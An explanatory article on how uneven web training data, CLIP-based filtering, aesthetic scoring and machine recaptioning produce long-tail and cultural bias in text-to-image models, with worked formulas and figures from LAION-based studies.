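# Long-tail and cultural bias in text-to-image models: how uneven training data shapes generated pictures

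## How text-to-image models learn, and three ways they fail

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and the image generator inside ChatGPT are well-known examples. Each is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers set those weights by training the network on images paired with captions. The first and largest collection of these pairs is called the pretraining data. Much of it comes from web pages, where the caption is often just the alt text, the description of an image in the page's code.

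A few concepts appear very often in the web data used for pretraining, and most appear rarely. A concept is anything that a prompt can name and a picture can show, such as a bird species, a dish or a festival. Researchers call the frequent concepts the head and the rare ones the long tail, after the shape of a chart that ranks concepts by how often they occur. There is no agreed cutoff between the two. Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *CuRe*, a benchmark of cultural artefacts such as dishes, garments and buildings, put Polish pierogi in the head and banku, a Ghanaian dumpling, in the long tail. They inferred this from a model's output, without counting training images. Pictures generated from the word "pierogi" closely resembled the same system's pictures of dumplings in general, with a similarity of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the figure for "banku" was 0.49.

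Because web data is heavily skewed towards North America and Europe, much of what people elsewhere eat, wear and build falls in the long tail. How this affects generated pictures depends on how the models learn.

### Training by removing noise

Most text-to-image systems that researchers have studied are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and then generate a picture by starting from noise alone. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) describes a single training step. The program picks a random training image and a random noise level, then adds that much noise to the image. The network receives the noisy image and predicts the noise. The program compares the prediction with the noise it added and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the image's caption. Training repeats this step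 a very large number of times.

In symbols, the network minimises a squared error:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon\big\|^2,\qquad x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\varepsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean training image, written as a long list of numbers, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise, an equally long list of random numbers. At noise level $t$, two fixed schedules, $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$, determine how much image and how much noise go into the mixture $x_t$. The caption, in numerical form, is $c$. The network $\varepsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, outputs a guess at the noise. The double bars and the square denote the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the guess and those of the true noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this sum over all training pairs, noise levels and draws of noise.

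Predicting the noise is partly a practical choice. A network could predict the clean image instead, and simple algebra converts one prediction into the other. However, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which popularised this loss, reports that predicting the image gave worse samples in early experiments. The full derivation also weights noise levels differently in the sum, but practitioners usually drop those weights, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains.

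What matters most for bias is the answer that a squared error rewards. No network can recover the exact noise from one noisy image, because many clean images could lie underneath. The best it can do, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, is to predict the average of the noise over all those possibilities. With a caption included, that ideal prediction is

$$\varepsilon^*(x,t,c)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,\varepsilon \mid x_t=x,\;c\,]$$

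and the average counts each possibility by how often it occurs in the training data. Suppose that 90 of every 100 training images with the caption "a house" show an American suburban house and 10 show houses from everywhere else. When the noise is so heavy that it hides everything, the ideal prediction leans nine parts to one towards the suburb.

Generation takes many small steps, and as the noise thins out, each picture settles on one kind of house rather than a blurry average. A perfectly trained model, sampled plainly, would still draw the rare houses about 10 times in 100. So the training objective explains why a model copies the proportions of its data, but not why it would exaggerate them.

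The same loss also does little to correct errors on rare concepts. If one caption in ten million mentions a particular coffee pot, that pot accounts for roughly a ten-millionth of the average error, so drawing it badly barely raises the loss.

### From prompt to picture

The image network works on numbers, so a text encoder splits the prompt into words or fragments of words and turns each into a list of numbers. The image network uses these lists at every step of generation. The encoder has also learned from data, and it can give an unfamiliar word numbers close to those of a familiar word that happens to be spelled similarly.

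Early versions of Stable Diffusion took their text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. In training, it learns to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers, and to give mismatched images and captions dissimilar ones. The similarity between the two lists is a score for how well an image and a text match. Developers have used that score to filter training data, and researchers use it to grade generated pictures, so a weakness in CLIP can affect how prompts are encoded, which images a model trains on, and how its pictures are graded.

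These blind spots can also involve ordinary things. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) needed to check whether an image showed the ordinary thing its caption mentioned, such as a house. Off-the-shelf CLIP reached an F1 score of 0.69 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). A small classifier that they trained on CLIP's image features, using labels from human annotators, reached 0.88. The features therefore contained much of the needed information, but CLIP's own matching score did not capture it.

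Generation runs the noise process backwards. *Tutorial on Diffusion Models for Imaging and Vision* (2024) describes it as a loop that starts from pure random noise. At each step, the network estimates the clean image, and the program mixes that estimate with the current noisy version and adds a little fresh noise. The loop repeats until a clean picture remains. The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise, so changing it gives a different picture for the same prompt. We therefore learn very little from one picture of an American house for the prompt "a house", and much more if a hundred seeds all give American houses.

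Plain sampling tends to follow the prompt loosely, and most diffusion systems correct this with guidance. During training, the program blanks out the caption in a small share of the examples, so that the network also learns to predict noise with no caption at all. At each generation step it then makes both predictions, and the program combines them:

$$\hat{\varepsilon}=\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

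The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the empty caption and $w$ is the guidance scale. The difference in brackets is what the prompt adds. With $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, and $w=1$ gives the ordinary captioned prediction. Values above 1 deliberately overshoot the captioned prediction. For example, if one entry of the prediction is 0.2 without the caption and 0.3 with it, the common Stable Diffusion default of $w=7.5$ gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Pictures made with these higher values match the prompt better and look crisper, and they usually vary less from seed to seed.

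### Three failures with different causes

People who complain of cultural bias in generated pictures may mean any of three things, and the difference starts with what the prompt says.

Sometimes a model draws a rare object wrongly. A jebena is the clay pot in which Ethiopians brew coffee. When Rege and colleagues gave OpenAI's DALL-E 3 the prompt "jebena, from Ethiopia", the results did not resemble pottery at all. The same system drew ceramic diyas, the small oil lamps of South Asia, accurately and consistently, so the model does not fail on an object just because it is non-Western. The jebena error is a failure of faithfulness, which is how closely a picture matches the real thing named in the prompt. One can check for it by comparing the picture with a photograph.

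This failure can have more than one source. In Rege and colleagues' example of banku, the name alone produced a bank, and the name with "Ghana" produced a man. A dumpling appeared only when the prompt also said that banku is a kind of dumpling, and it looked generic to Ghanaian eyes. The text encoder apparently mistook "banku" for the more familiar word "bank", while the generic dumpling seems to result from training the image network on too few pictures of banku. Similar failures occur with subjects that have nothing to do with culture. *Selecting Fine-Tuning Examples by Quizzing VLMs* (Ji and Adar, 2025) notes that diffusion models draw "a bird" well but tend to blend the Mountain Bluebird with the Western and Eastern Bluebirds, which differ in chest colour.

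A prompt such as "a house" is underspecified. It names no country, so a picture of a house from anywhere is correct. The fault, called default bias, appears only across many seeds, when the same few places keep recurring. According to Basu and colleagues, earlier studies found that generated pictures lean strongly towards the United States and India, which also shows that a default need not be Western. The model may still be able to draw a Ghanaian house for a user who asks for one. As the earlier "a house" example showed, a model can produce default bias just by faithfully copying the uneven proportions in its training data.

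Stereotyping appears when the prompt does name a culture. A prompt for a car in India repeatedly produces old, dilapidated cars. Each picture may be plausible, since such cars exist, but the set reduces the country to one familiar and unflattering feature. A shortage of training images explains this poorly. India is one of the two countries that generated pictures already lean towards, and Basu and colleagues found that countries with more images in the training data had only moderately more variety among those images. They also generated country-specific pictures with an early Stable Diffusion model and found them realistic but far less varied than real photographs. The cause may be which photographs of a country reach the web and how people caption them.

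Guidance can make it worse. In idealised form, guidance multiplies the chance of each picture $x$ by a factor that rewards being typical of the prompt:

$$p_w(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\left[\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right]^{w}$$

In an invented example, old cars make up 10% of all car pictures in the training data, and 30% of the car pictures whose captions mention India. Plain sampling, with $w=1$, produces an old car in 30% of pictures of Indian cars. At $w=3$, the formula raises this to 86%. Most Indian cars in the data are not old, but guidance favors old cars because they are more common in the Indian pictures than in car pictures overall. Real samplers follow this formula only loosely, so the example shows how guidance could produce a stereotype, but not how much it contributes to any real one.

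The distinction matters because adding photographs does not fix every failure. More photographs of jebenas might well teach a model to draw a jebena, but they would not change the houses it draws when the prompt names no country. More photographs of dilapidated Indian cars would reinforce the stereotype.

### The systems of late 2026

Diffusion is still in commercial use. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a diffusion-based model with 20 billion weights, released in August 2026, that turns random noise into an image step by step. It is trained with a flow-matching loss, which is closely related to the noise-prediction loss, but the network predicts the direction between noise and image instead of the noise. The standard version of this loss is also a squared error, so the point about averages still applies.

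Other systems are autoregressive. They treat a picture as a sequence of small pieces and predict one piece after another, much as a language model predicts words. OpenAI described the image generator it added to GPT-4o in March 2025 as autoregressive. Frequency still matters, because such a model learns how often each piece follows the ones before it, but the noise-removal formulas do not apply. OpenAI has said less about its later systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the company would not say whether Images 2.0, from 2026, is diffusion, autoregressive or a hybrid. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* does not give the architecture either. These products are widely used. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6*, published on November 4, 2026, puts the output of its services at 4 billion images a week.

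Even less is known about the training data of the leading systems. The OpenAI card lists three broad sources: public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this summary should cover the datasets, the names of the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) and the content they scraped. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026.

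The disclosures so far give little detail. Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than a billion images. In the field for large public datasets, it gives only "a wide variety of data publicly accessible online", and it keeps the crawlers' names confidential. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) also reports more than a billion images but gives more detail, stating that the training text is in English and that the web crawl is skewed towards a handful of large social platforms and image hosts. Its examples of prominent country domains include Japan, Germany, Russia, China and Brazil, but not India or any African country. This is at best weak evidence that India and Africa are underrepresented, because many Indian and African sites use ".com" and the summary doesn't count images by country.

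The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades these documents. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives OpenAI's Images 2.0 a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Midjourney a D and a D+. The lab could not find a summary for Google's Imagen 4 Fast. Some smaller developers do much better. Bria AI's FIBO model, for example, gets a B+ and an A+.

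Without access to the training data, nobody outside these companies can check how often a jebena appears in it and compare that count with the generated pictures. Most of the evidence about causes therefore comes from older models whose training data people can inspect. Basu and colleagues could compare generated pictures with training images because they used Stable Diffusion v1.3, which was trained on the public LAION collection. Using another collection as a substitute for the training data makes results hard to interpret. Ji and Adar tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 topics and found almost no relation between the quality of its pictures and the number of photographs of each topic on Wikimedia Commons (a correlation of 0.135). This could mean that frequency matters little, or only that Wikimedia poorly reflects what was in the training data.

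It is unclear how well the older results apply to the systems of 2026. DALL-E 3, which failed to draw the jebena correctly, was due to be retired in May 2026. The early open models learned largely from alt text, but Microsoft's summary describes extensive recaptioning of training images by other AI models. A new caption could add a name that the web page left out or drop one that it contained.

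## How collection and filtering make the training data uneven

LAION-5B, the public dataset used to train the early Stable Diffusion models, has 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. Its makers published their rules and code, so we can trace where a photograph might be dropped. But much of the unevenness exists before collection begins.

### Who puts pictures online

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) gathered 100 billion image-text pairs from the web with very little filtering and reported their languages. English made up 35.4% and Japanese 8.8%. Hindi, which several hundred million people speak, made up 0.27%, Bengali 0.11% and Swahili 0.05%. Countries with richer economies also appear more often in image-text data. Basu and colleagues found this pattern in English captions, and *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*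 (2026) found it in five image-text collections.

Many photographs of poorer countries come from visitors. *Flickr Africa* (Naggita, LaChance and Xiang, 2023) studied pictures of people from every African country on the photo-sharing site Flickr and found that non-local photographers had taken a substantial number of them. An exact share is hard to get, because a photograph rarely records where the photographer lives. *REVISE* (2020), a tool for auditing image collections, estimates it by counting pictures with text in a language other than the country's own. By this measure, many countries with few pictures also have few by local people. The measure is rough, because a Moroccan may well write in English, and the tool would count an American visiting Nigeria as a local.

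It is less clear that tourists' pictures look different from locals' pictures. REVISE compared the two groups automatically and found no notable difference. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at a test set with 100 pictures for each of 36 languages. Tourists seemed to have taken most of the non-Western pictures, and 12% of those from the Arab world showed cars. A model trained on many such pictures could still learn little about how people in those places live.

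### From web page to caption

The non-profit LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *LAION-5B*, by Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, reports that each snapshot of the archive covered around 3 billion pages at the time. LAION's program read the code of each page and kept the address of every image that had alt text, using that text as the caption.

An image without alt text was left out at this stage, however good it was. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22% of home-page images had no alt text. Site owners often write alt text to rank higher in search engines, so a shop has much more reason to add it than a family blog does.

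A language detector then sorted the captions. In the finished dataset, 2.32 billion are in English, 2.26 billion are in other languages, and 1.27 billion have no clear language. The last group contains many short captions, often just the name of a product or place. A photograph captioned only "jebena" could easily end up there. The sorting removed nothing, but early versions of Stable Diffusion learned largely from the English part.

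LAION also dropped captions shorter than five characters and image files smaller than 5 kilobytes. The caption rule removes junk such as "img", but also "pho" and "naan". It affects Chinese and Japanese more, because two characters can form a whole word in those languages.

The program's method for removing duplicates was equally simple. It dropped an image only if the same web address had already appeared, so if a thousand shops post one product photograph at a thousand addresses, all the copies stay. This favors the images people copy most, while a snapshot of banku that appears on a single page counts once.

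### Keeping only English

Training on English captions alone would do little harm if they covered the world evenly. Pouget and colleagues tested this by training the same CLIP-style model on three versions of one web collection. The first contained only image-caption pairs with English captions, the second included captions in every language, and the third used the second version's images with the captions translated into English by Google Translate. Each model saw 10 billion pairs, and they trained three copies of each to measure chance variation. The table gives the percentage of test pictures each model named correctly.

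| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street: household objects, 63 countries | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Google Landmarks: 884 landmarks, 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE: everyday objects, six world regions | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL: concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet: a standard test, mostly Western pictures | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

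The errors were clearest with landmarks. The English-only model misidentified the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto, and the cathedral of São Paulo as the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal. The model trained on all languages identified both correctly.

On everyday objects the gains are only a point or two, and most appear only with translation, probably because the test labels are in English. Accuracy also differs widely by household income, which the averages don't show. On Dollar Street, the English-only model was right for 62.4% of pictures from the richest households and 29.9% of those from the poorest. Training on the translated world data narrowed that gap from 32.5 percentage points to 27.4.

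The difference was bigger when the team tested whether a simple classifier could tell where a picture was taken, using each model's image features and up to 25 example pictures per country. The classifier picked the right country for 23% of GeoDE pictures with features from the English-only model, and for 37% with features from the model trained on translated world data. The English-only model had apparently learned less about the visual differences between countries.

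The order of training also mattered. A model trained first on worldwide data and then on English data could match the English-only model on ImageNet and still do somewhat better on landmarks. Training on English data first and adding worldwide data later gave a worse trade-off between the two.

These models recognise pictures rather than generate them, so the results don't directly measure how well a generator would draw the Milad Tower. The results are still relevant because image generators depend on models of this kind, and LAION used one to choose its pictures.

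### The CLIP filter

LAION's largest cut came from CLIP. For an image $I$ and caption $T$, the filter computes the cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers that CLIP's encoders, $f$ and $g$, produce:

$$s(I,T)=\frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\|f(I)\|\,\|g(T)\|}$$

LAION dropped English image-text pairs with a CLIP similarity score below 0.28, and used a multilingual version of CLIP to drop all other pairs below 0.26. People chose these thresholds by inspecting test results, according to *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the post that announced the dataset. This filtering removed about 90% of the more than 50 billion candidate pairs.

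A caption may score low because it is wrong or because CLIP has learned little about a word in it. The filter treats both cases the same way, so it could discard an accurately labelled photograph of a jebena along with spam. CLIP's own training data was also selective. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI collected about 400 million pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 search queries. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset inherits CLIP's flaws and biases.

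Developers accept this because filtering works well on the usual tests. In an experiment in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025), a small model trained on an unfiltered pool classified 2.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly. New filters that kept a quarter of the pool raised accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, but did not beat filtering by the plain CLIP score.

Hong and colleagues measured whose pictures the filter removes. They used 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, the raw data of DataComp, an academic benchmark for comparing filters. Following DataComp's practice, they kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. English captions made up about 36% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed, which implies that about 20% of the rest did. Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates among the other languages, and languages that were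 rarer in the pool tended to have lower ones. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification. Websites with non-Western country domains also tended to have low pass rates, while stock-photo sites had some of the highest.

The pattern was similar for gender. Before filtering, among about 11,000 images in which a face-analysis program detected exactly one face, the program labelled 42% more as male than as female. After filtering, it was 64% more. Captions with words such as "gay" or "transgender" also passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. Race fit the pattern less closely. In a rough automatic classification, images of Black people passed most often and images of Asian people least often, with images of white people in between.

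Language accounts for part of the regional gap. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the differences between Western and non-Western sources shrank, and some non-Western sources had high pass rates. Alt text is also written more carefully on some websites than on others, which would affect pass rates even if CLIP had learned every word. The audit therefore shows whose pictures the filter removes, but not how much of the loss is due to gaps in what CLIP learned.

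In a follow-up that held language constant, Wang and colleagues trained one model on 5 billion randomly chosen English pairs and another on 5 billion English pairs selected by a CLIP filter. After 30 billion training examples, including repeats, the model trained on filtered pairs made slightly fewer errors on Western tests (22.1% against 23.2%) but more on tests of cultural diversity (55.0% against 49.5%). A model trained on pairs selected by a different filter, which the team had trained on web data, had an error rate of 61.8% on the cultural tests.

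The CLIP filter lowered cultural scores mostly on tests of where a picture was taken. When naming household objects in Dollar Street, the CLIP-filtered model scored only 2 points lower than the unfiltered one, and the model trained with the other filter scored 2 points higher. So filtering seems to remove local detail more than the ability to recognise household objects. The gap on the cultural tests grew with longer training, from less than 1 point after a billion examples to more than 5 by the end.

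Filters can also favor certain kinds of composition. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) compared three large collections and found that DataComp had the fewest different objects per image. This is probably because DataComp selects images that resemble those in ImageNet, which tend to show one central object. A photo of a single dish would fit that pattern better than a photo of a crowded festival.

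Newer filtering methods have not removed this unevenness. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly filters its own training data, and warns that it tends to choose examples that fit what it has already learned. The method mixes other data back in to counter this. The paper also suggests filtering some groups less strictly than others, but that requires knowing which group each picture belongs to.

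### Safety tags and aesthetic scores

LAION tried to remove illegal images but only tagged other unsafe ones, leaving users to decide whether to drop them. Its classifier flagged about 3% of the dataset, with little difference between English (2.9%) and other languages (3.3%), though these rates don't show which pictures it flagged by mistake. The filter for illegal content missed some images of child sexual abuse, and LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found them.

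DataComp applied its safety filters to both text and images before the CLIP step. Hong and colleagues did not audit these filters for bias, but they cite earlier research in which hate-speech detectors were more likely to label text by African Americans as offensive.

Developers of image generators often want attractive pictures too. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor uses CLIP's description of an image to score its attractiveness from 1 to 10. About 1.2 billion images with English captions score at least 4.5, and only about 625,000 score at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected this way, and researchers often use the stricter set for fine-tuning.

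*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced whose taste the score reflects. About 60% of the predictor's training images came from an English-language photography contest site. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87% of the ratings. LAION's founder decided how to combine the sources largely by his own judgement of the results.

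The team then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. None of the 6,191 images of art from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas scored 6 or higher. Of 13,054 images of Islamic art, 15 did, compared with 483 of 2,289 European paintings. Taylor and colleagues see a Western bias in this, but the kind of object matters at least as much as where it comes from. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department, and Japanese woodblock prints scored very well. The predictor gives high scores to flat, realistic pictures and low scores to photographs of objects. Either way, a culture whose art consists of masks, textiles and pots will lose most of its images from the training data.

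The scores for pictures of people follow a different pattern. Images whose captions mention women, Hindus or Christians were more likely than chance to reach 6.5, and those whose captions mention men, Muslims or Jews were less likely. Images whose captions mention Asians or Africans did better than those whose captions mention Europeans, but this may only be because people seldom describe Europeans as "European" in captions.

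### Captions written by machines

Alt text is often useless as a description because it may be a file name, a list of keywords or an advertisement. Many developers now use another model to write a new caption for each image. These captions usually cover more of what is visible, but they can omit the names of rare concepts. Suppose a photograph has the alt text "Jebena, Addis Ababa" and the captioning model writes "a black clay pot with a long neck on a wooden table". The new caption describes the picture better, but training an image generator on it does not help the generator connect the word "jebena" with the pot.

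The evidence on how often this happens is indirect. In 2022 LAION generated at least 40 captions per image with a captioning model called BLIP, and used CLIP to pick the best. Beaumont reports that human raters gave the selected captions an average of 3.8 out of 5, against 3.9 for captions that people had written for a standard dataset. Fewer than 10% contained obvious errors that people would avoid through common sense and knowledge of the world. But a caption doesn't have to be specific to do well in such a test, as one published example about an orange cat looking in a mirror shows. A rater who sees a clay pot and reads "a clay pot" has no reason to mark the caption down. Using CLIP to pick the captions could make them even more generic, since CLIP may well score a generic phrase higher than a name it has barely learned.

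BASIC, a CLIP-style model, is a more drastic case. Schuhmann and colleagues note that its developers turned 5 billion of 6.6 billion captions into plain lists of category names, and that the model still did very well on ImageNet, the standard test. Those captions lost every concept outside the list of categories, but the ImageNet score did not reveal the loss.

A captioning model can also give the wrong name. It might label the Milad Tower as the CN Tower, as the English-only model in *No Filter* did, and the image generator would then learn the mistake. Including the original alt text alongside the new caption reduces both risks but also keeps some of the junk.

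### Generated pictures in the next training set

People post generated pictures online, where the next crawl can pick them up. OpenAI's services produce 4 billion images a week, enough to match the size of LAION-5B in about ten days, though many of them never reach a public page. Developers also add generated images on purpose. Taylor and colleagues point out that the 2024 model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large lists synthetic data among its training material.

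Rare content can disappear by chance when models train on the output of earlier models. A concept that appears in one picture in a million has a 37% probability of being absent from a random set of a million pictures. If it is absent, a model trained only on that set cannot recover it. With billions of pictures, this matters only for extremely rare concepts.

Guidance already makes generated pictures more typical than the training data, and filtering can make them more typical still. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) tested CLIP scores as a way to choose generated images for training, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The highest-scoring images were consistently closer to typical real pictures than to unusual ones, as measured by three different image encoders. Training on CLIP's selection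 also gave much poorer results than training on images chosen by other methods. The test covered a single round of selection within common classes, so it shows a loss of unusual cats and trucks but not whether selection would also remove rare subjects, such as a little-known dish.

Even a modest preference for typical pictures compounds over many rounds of generation and filtering. In an invented example, 10% of the houses in a training set are unusual, and each round keeps an unusual house half as often as a typical one. Their share falls to 5.3% after one round, 2.7% after two and 1.4% after three. Researchers call this progressive loss model collapse. The example assumes that every new model trains only on generated pictures, which is a harsher condition than on the real web. If half of each new training set consists of fresh photographs in the original proportions, the share of unusual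 houses levels off at about 6.7%.

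## How often concepts, countries and kinds of people appear in the data

Researchers measure how uneven a dataset is after collection and filtering by counting the image-caption pairs that show each concept. For a web dataset, every count is an estimate, because the images have only captions that people wrote for their own purposes, without the labels that would mark every tiger in a small labelled collection.

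### Counting a concept

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five datasets. The largest was LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B with about 400 million image-text pairs. They took the concepts from 27 standard tests of image models. Some are class names, such as "goldfish", and others are nouns from test captions and prompts, such as "hat".

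To count each concept, a program first reduced the words of every caption to their basic forms, so that "tigers" became "tiger", and indexed which captions contained which words. A recognition model called RAM++ then tagged each image with whichever of the 4,029 concepts it detected. A concept's count was the number of image-caption pairs in which it appeared in both the caption and the tags.

Counting concepts in captions alone would be unreliable, because many captions don't describe the picture. A caption that mentions a house may belong to a portrait of the people who live there. Udandarao and colleagues called a pair mismatched if its caption and image had no concepts in common. By this measure, 5% of pairs in LAION-400M were mismatched, about 17% in each of two datasets called Conceptual Captions, and 36% in YFCC-15M, which comes from Flickr. LAION-400M's CLIP filter alone doesn't seem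 to explain its low figure, because LAION-Aesthetics went through a similar filter and 14% of its pairs were mismatched.

Counting an image only when its caption and RAM++ tags agree may somewhat understate how often rare concepts appear. If RAM++ cannot recognize a jebena, the count will leave out correctly captioned photographs of jebenas.

Synonyms cause another kind of undercount. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, found that "ATM" is ten times as common in LAION captions as "cash machine", so a search for only "cash machine" would miss most of the machines. They asked ChatGPT for common synonyms for each concept and searched the captions for all of them. They searched only the text, which for LAION-400M takes up 60 gigabytes, while the images would have taken about 10 terabytes.

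A wider search also finds more captions that use a word in another sense. A search for "tiger" finds tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods. Parashar and colleagues gave a language model, Llama 2, each caption with a definition of the concept and asked whether the caption used the word in that sense. They adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the captions that passed were correct, using a check set of 32 pairs per concept. For "Samoyed" they chose the definition of the dog breed, which suited a test about dogs, but counting pictures of the Siberian people with the same name would require the opposite filter.

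The 85% figure is the share of passing captions that were right, and it doesn't account for relevant captions the search missed. ChatGPT probably knows more alternative names for a sneaker than for a Ghanaian dumpling, so the search likely missed a larger share of the captions for rare concepts.

In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues describe a different filter for words with double meanings. It uses CLIP's text encoder to compare each caption with a definition, so that a caption about a crane loading a ship does not count towards the bird. On LAION-400M, the filter left 3.26 million images covering 943 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and none for the other 57.

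### The shape of the long tail

A few concepts dominated all five datasets. Udandarao and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of concepts appeared at almost negligible rates relative to the size of the dataset. The 290 rarest included the wormsnake, the tropical kingbird and eggnog. Eggnog is a familiar drink in the United States, so the tail contains Western things too. But the list of concepts came from standard tests, which leave out most of the world's local dishes and garments, and a fuller list would probably have a longer tail.

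A power law is a simple way to describe such a shape. If $f(1)$ is the number of pictures of the commonest concept, the concept at rank $r$ has

$$f(r)=\frac{f(1)}{r^{s}}$$

pictures, where a larger exponent $s$ means a steeper drop. The table shows two invented datasets with 10,000 concepts each, in which the commonest concept has 10 million pictures.

| Rank of concept | Pictures if s = 1 | Pictures if s = 1.5 |
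|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 316,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 316 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

With $s=1$, the 100 most common concepts, 1% of the list, account for 53% of all appearances. With $s=1.5$, they account for 93%. Doubling the dataset would double every number in the table but leave those percentages unchanged. A filter that removed 90% of pairs evenly would leave the last concept in the right-hand column with one picture.

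Concepts that are common in one dataset tend to be common in others, even when the data were collected differently. The smaller Conceptual Captions dataset, CC-3M, has captions with proper names removed, YFCC-15M consists of Flickr users' photographs, and LAION-400M comes from a general web crawl. When Udandarao and colleagues compared how often the same concepts appeared in different datasets, they found correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

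These correlations are not quite consistent with each other. YFCC-15M correlates at 0.96 with CC-3M and at 0.97 with the larger CC-12M. If every comparison covered the same concepts, CC-3M and CC-12M would have to correlate at 0.86 or more, but the reported figure is 0.79. The comparisons probably used slightly different sets of concepts. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern when they ranked the ImageNet classes by how often each appeared in LAION-400M. Classes that were rare there also tended to be rare in five other datasets, one of which had 2.5 billion pairs.

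Developers have tried to even out the counts while collecting the data. They trained MetaCLIP, a CLIP-style model, on images gathered with about 500,000 search phrases, with a limit of 20,000 images per phrase. Parashar and colleagues found that the average was only about 1,200 images per phrase. More than half of the phrases had fewer than 50, including "poke bonnet", a traditional hat. A limit reduces the number of images of common concepts, but it can't add photographs of hats that hardly anyone has put online. Even for common concepts the control is rough, because "sneaker" and "running shoes" have separate limits, and pictures of keyboards often include computer mice.

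### Which countries the captions name

Images are harder to count by country than by subject, since a kitchen in Peru may look much like one in Poland. Basu and colleagues relied on place names in captions. They chose 20 everyday subjects found worldwide, including houses, kitchens, roads, beaches, flags and wedding dresses. For each, they took up to a million image-caption pairs from three English-language datasets: DataComp, CC-12M and Re-LAION, a cleaned-up release of LAION-5B.

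Place names are also ambiguous. "Buffalo" may mean a city or an animal, and "Cambridge" may be in England or Massachusetts. Basu and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the place name in each caption. A program then looked up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a large database of places, and Gemini used them to choose the country. The classifier they had trained on CLIP's image features then removed pairs whose image did not show the house or road.

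Gemini found 93% of the countries it should have found in 5,000 hand-labelled LAION captions, and 91% of the countries it assigned were correct. It did about as well on sentences about ten countries with small economies, such as Botswana, Tajikistan and Yemen, where it found 91% and was correct on 95% of those it assigned. An older, standard tool for tagging names found 57% of the countries in the captions but only 21% in the sentences about small economies, so a count made with it would have exaggerated how rare those countries are.

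Even with the better method, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada made up 48% of the captions that named a place. Africa, with almost a fifth of the world's people, had 3.8%, and South America had 1.8%. In Re-LAION, 15 countries accounted for 77% of such captions, and 12 of the top 15 countries were the same in all three datasets.

Each region's share varies widely by subject. North America had 69% of the valleys in Re-LAION but only 22% of the houses, while Europe had 61% of the houses. Asia had the largest share of jewelry, at 40%. Property listings may explain much of Europe's share of houses; one published example caption advertises a detached house for sale in Rochester, England.

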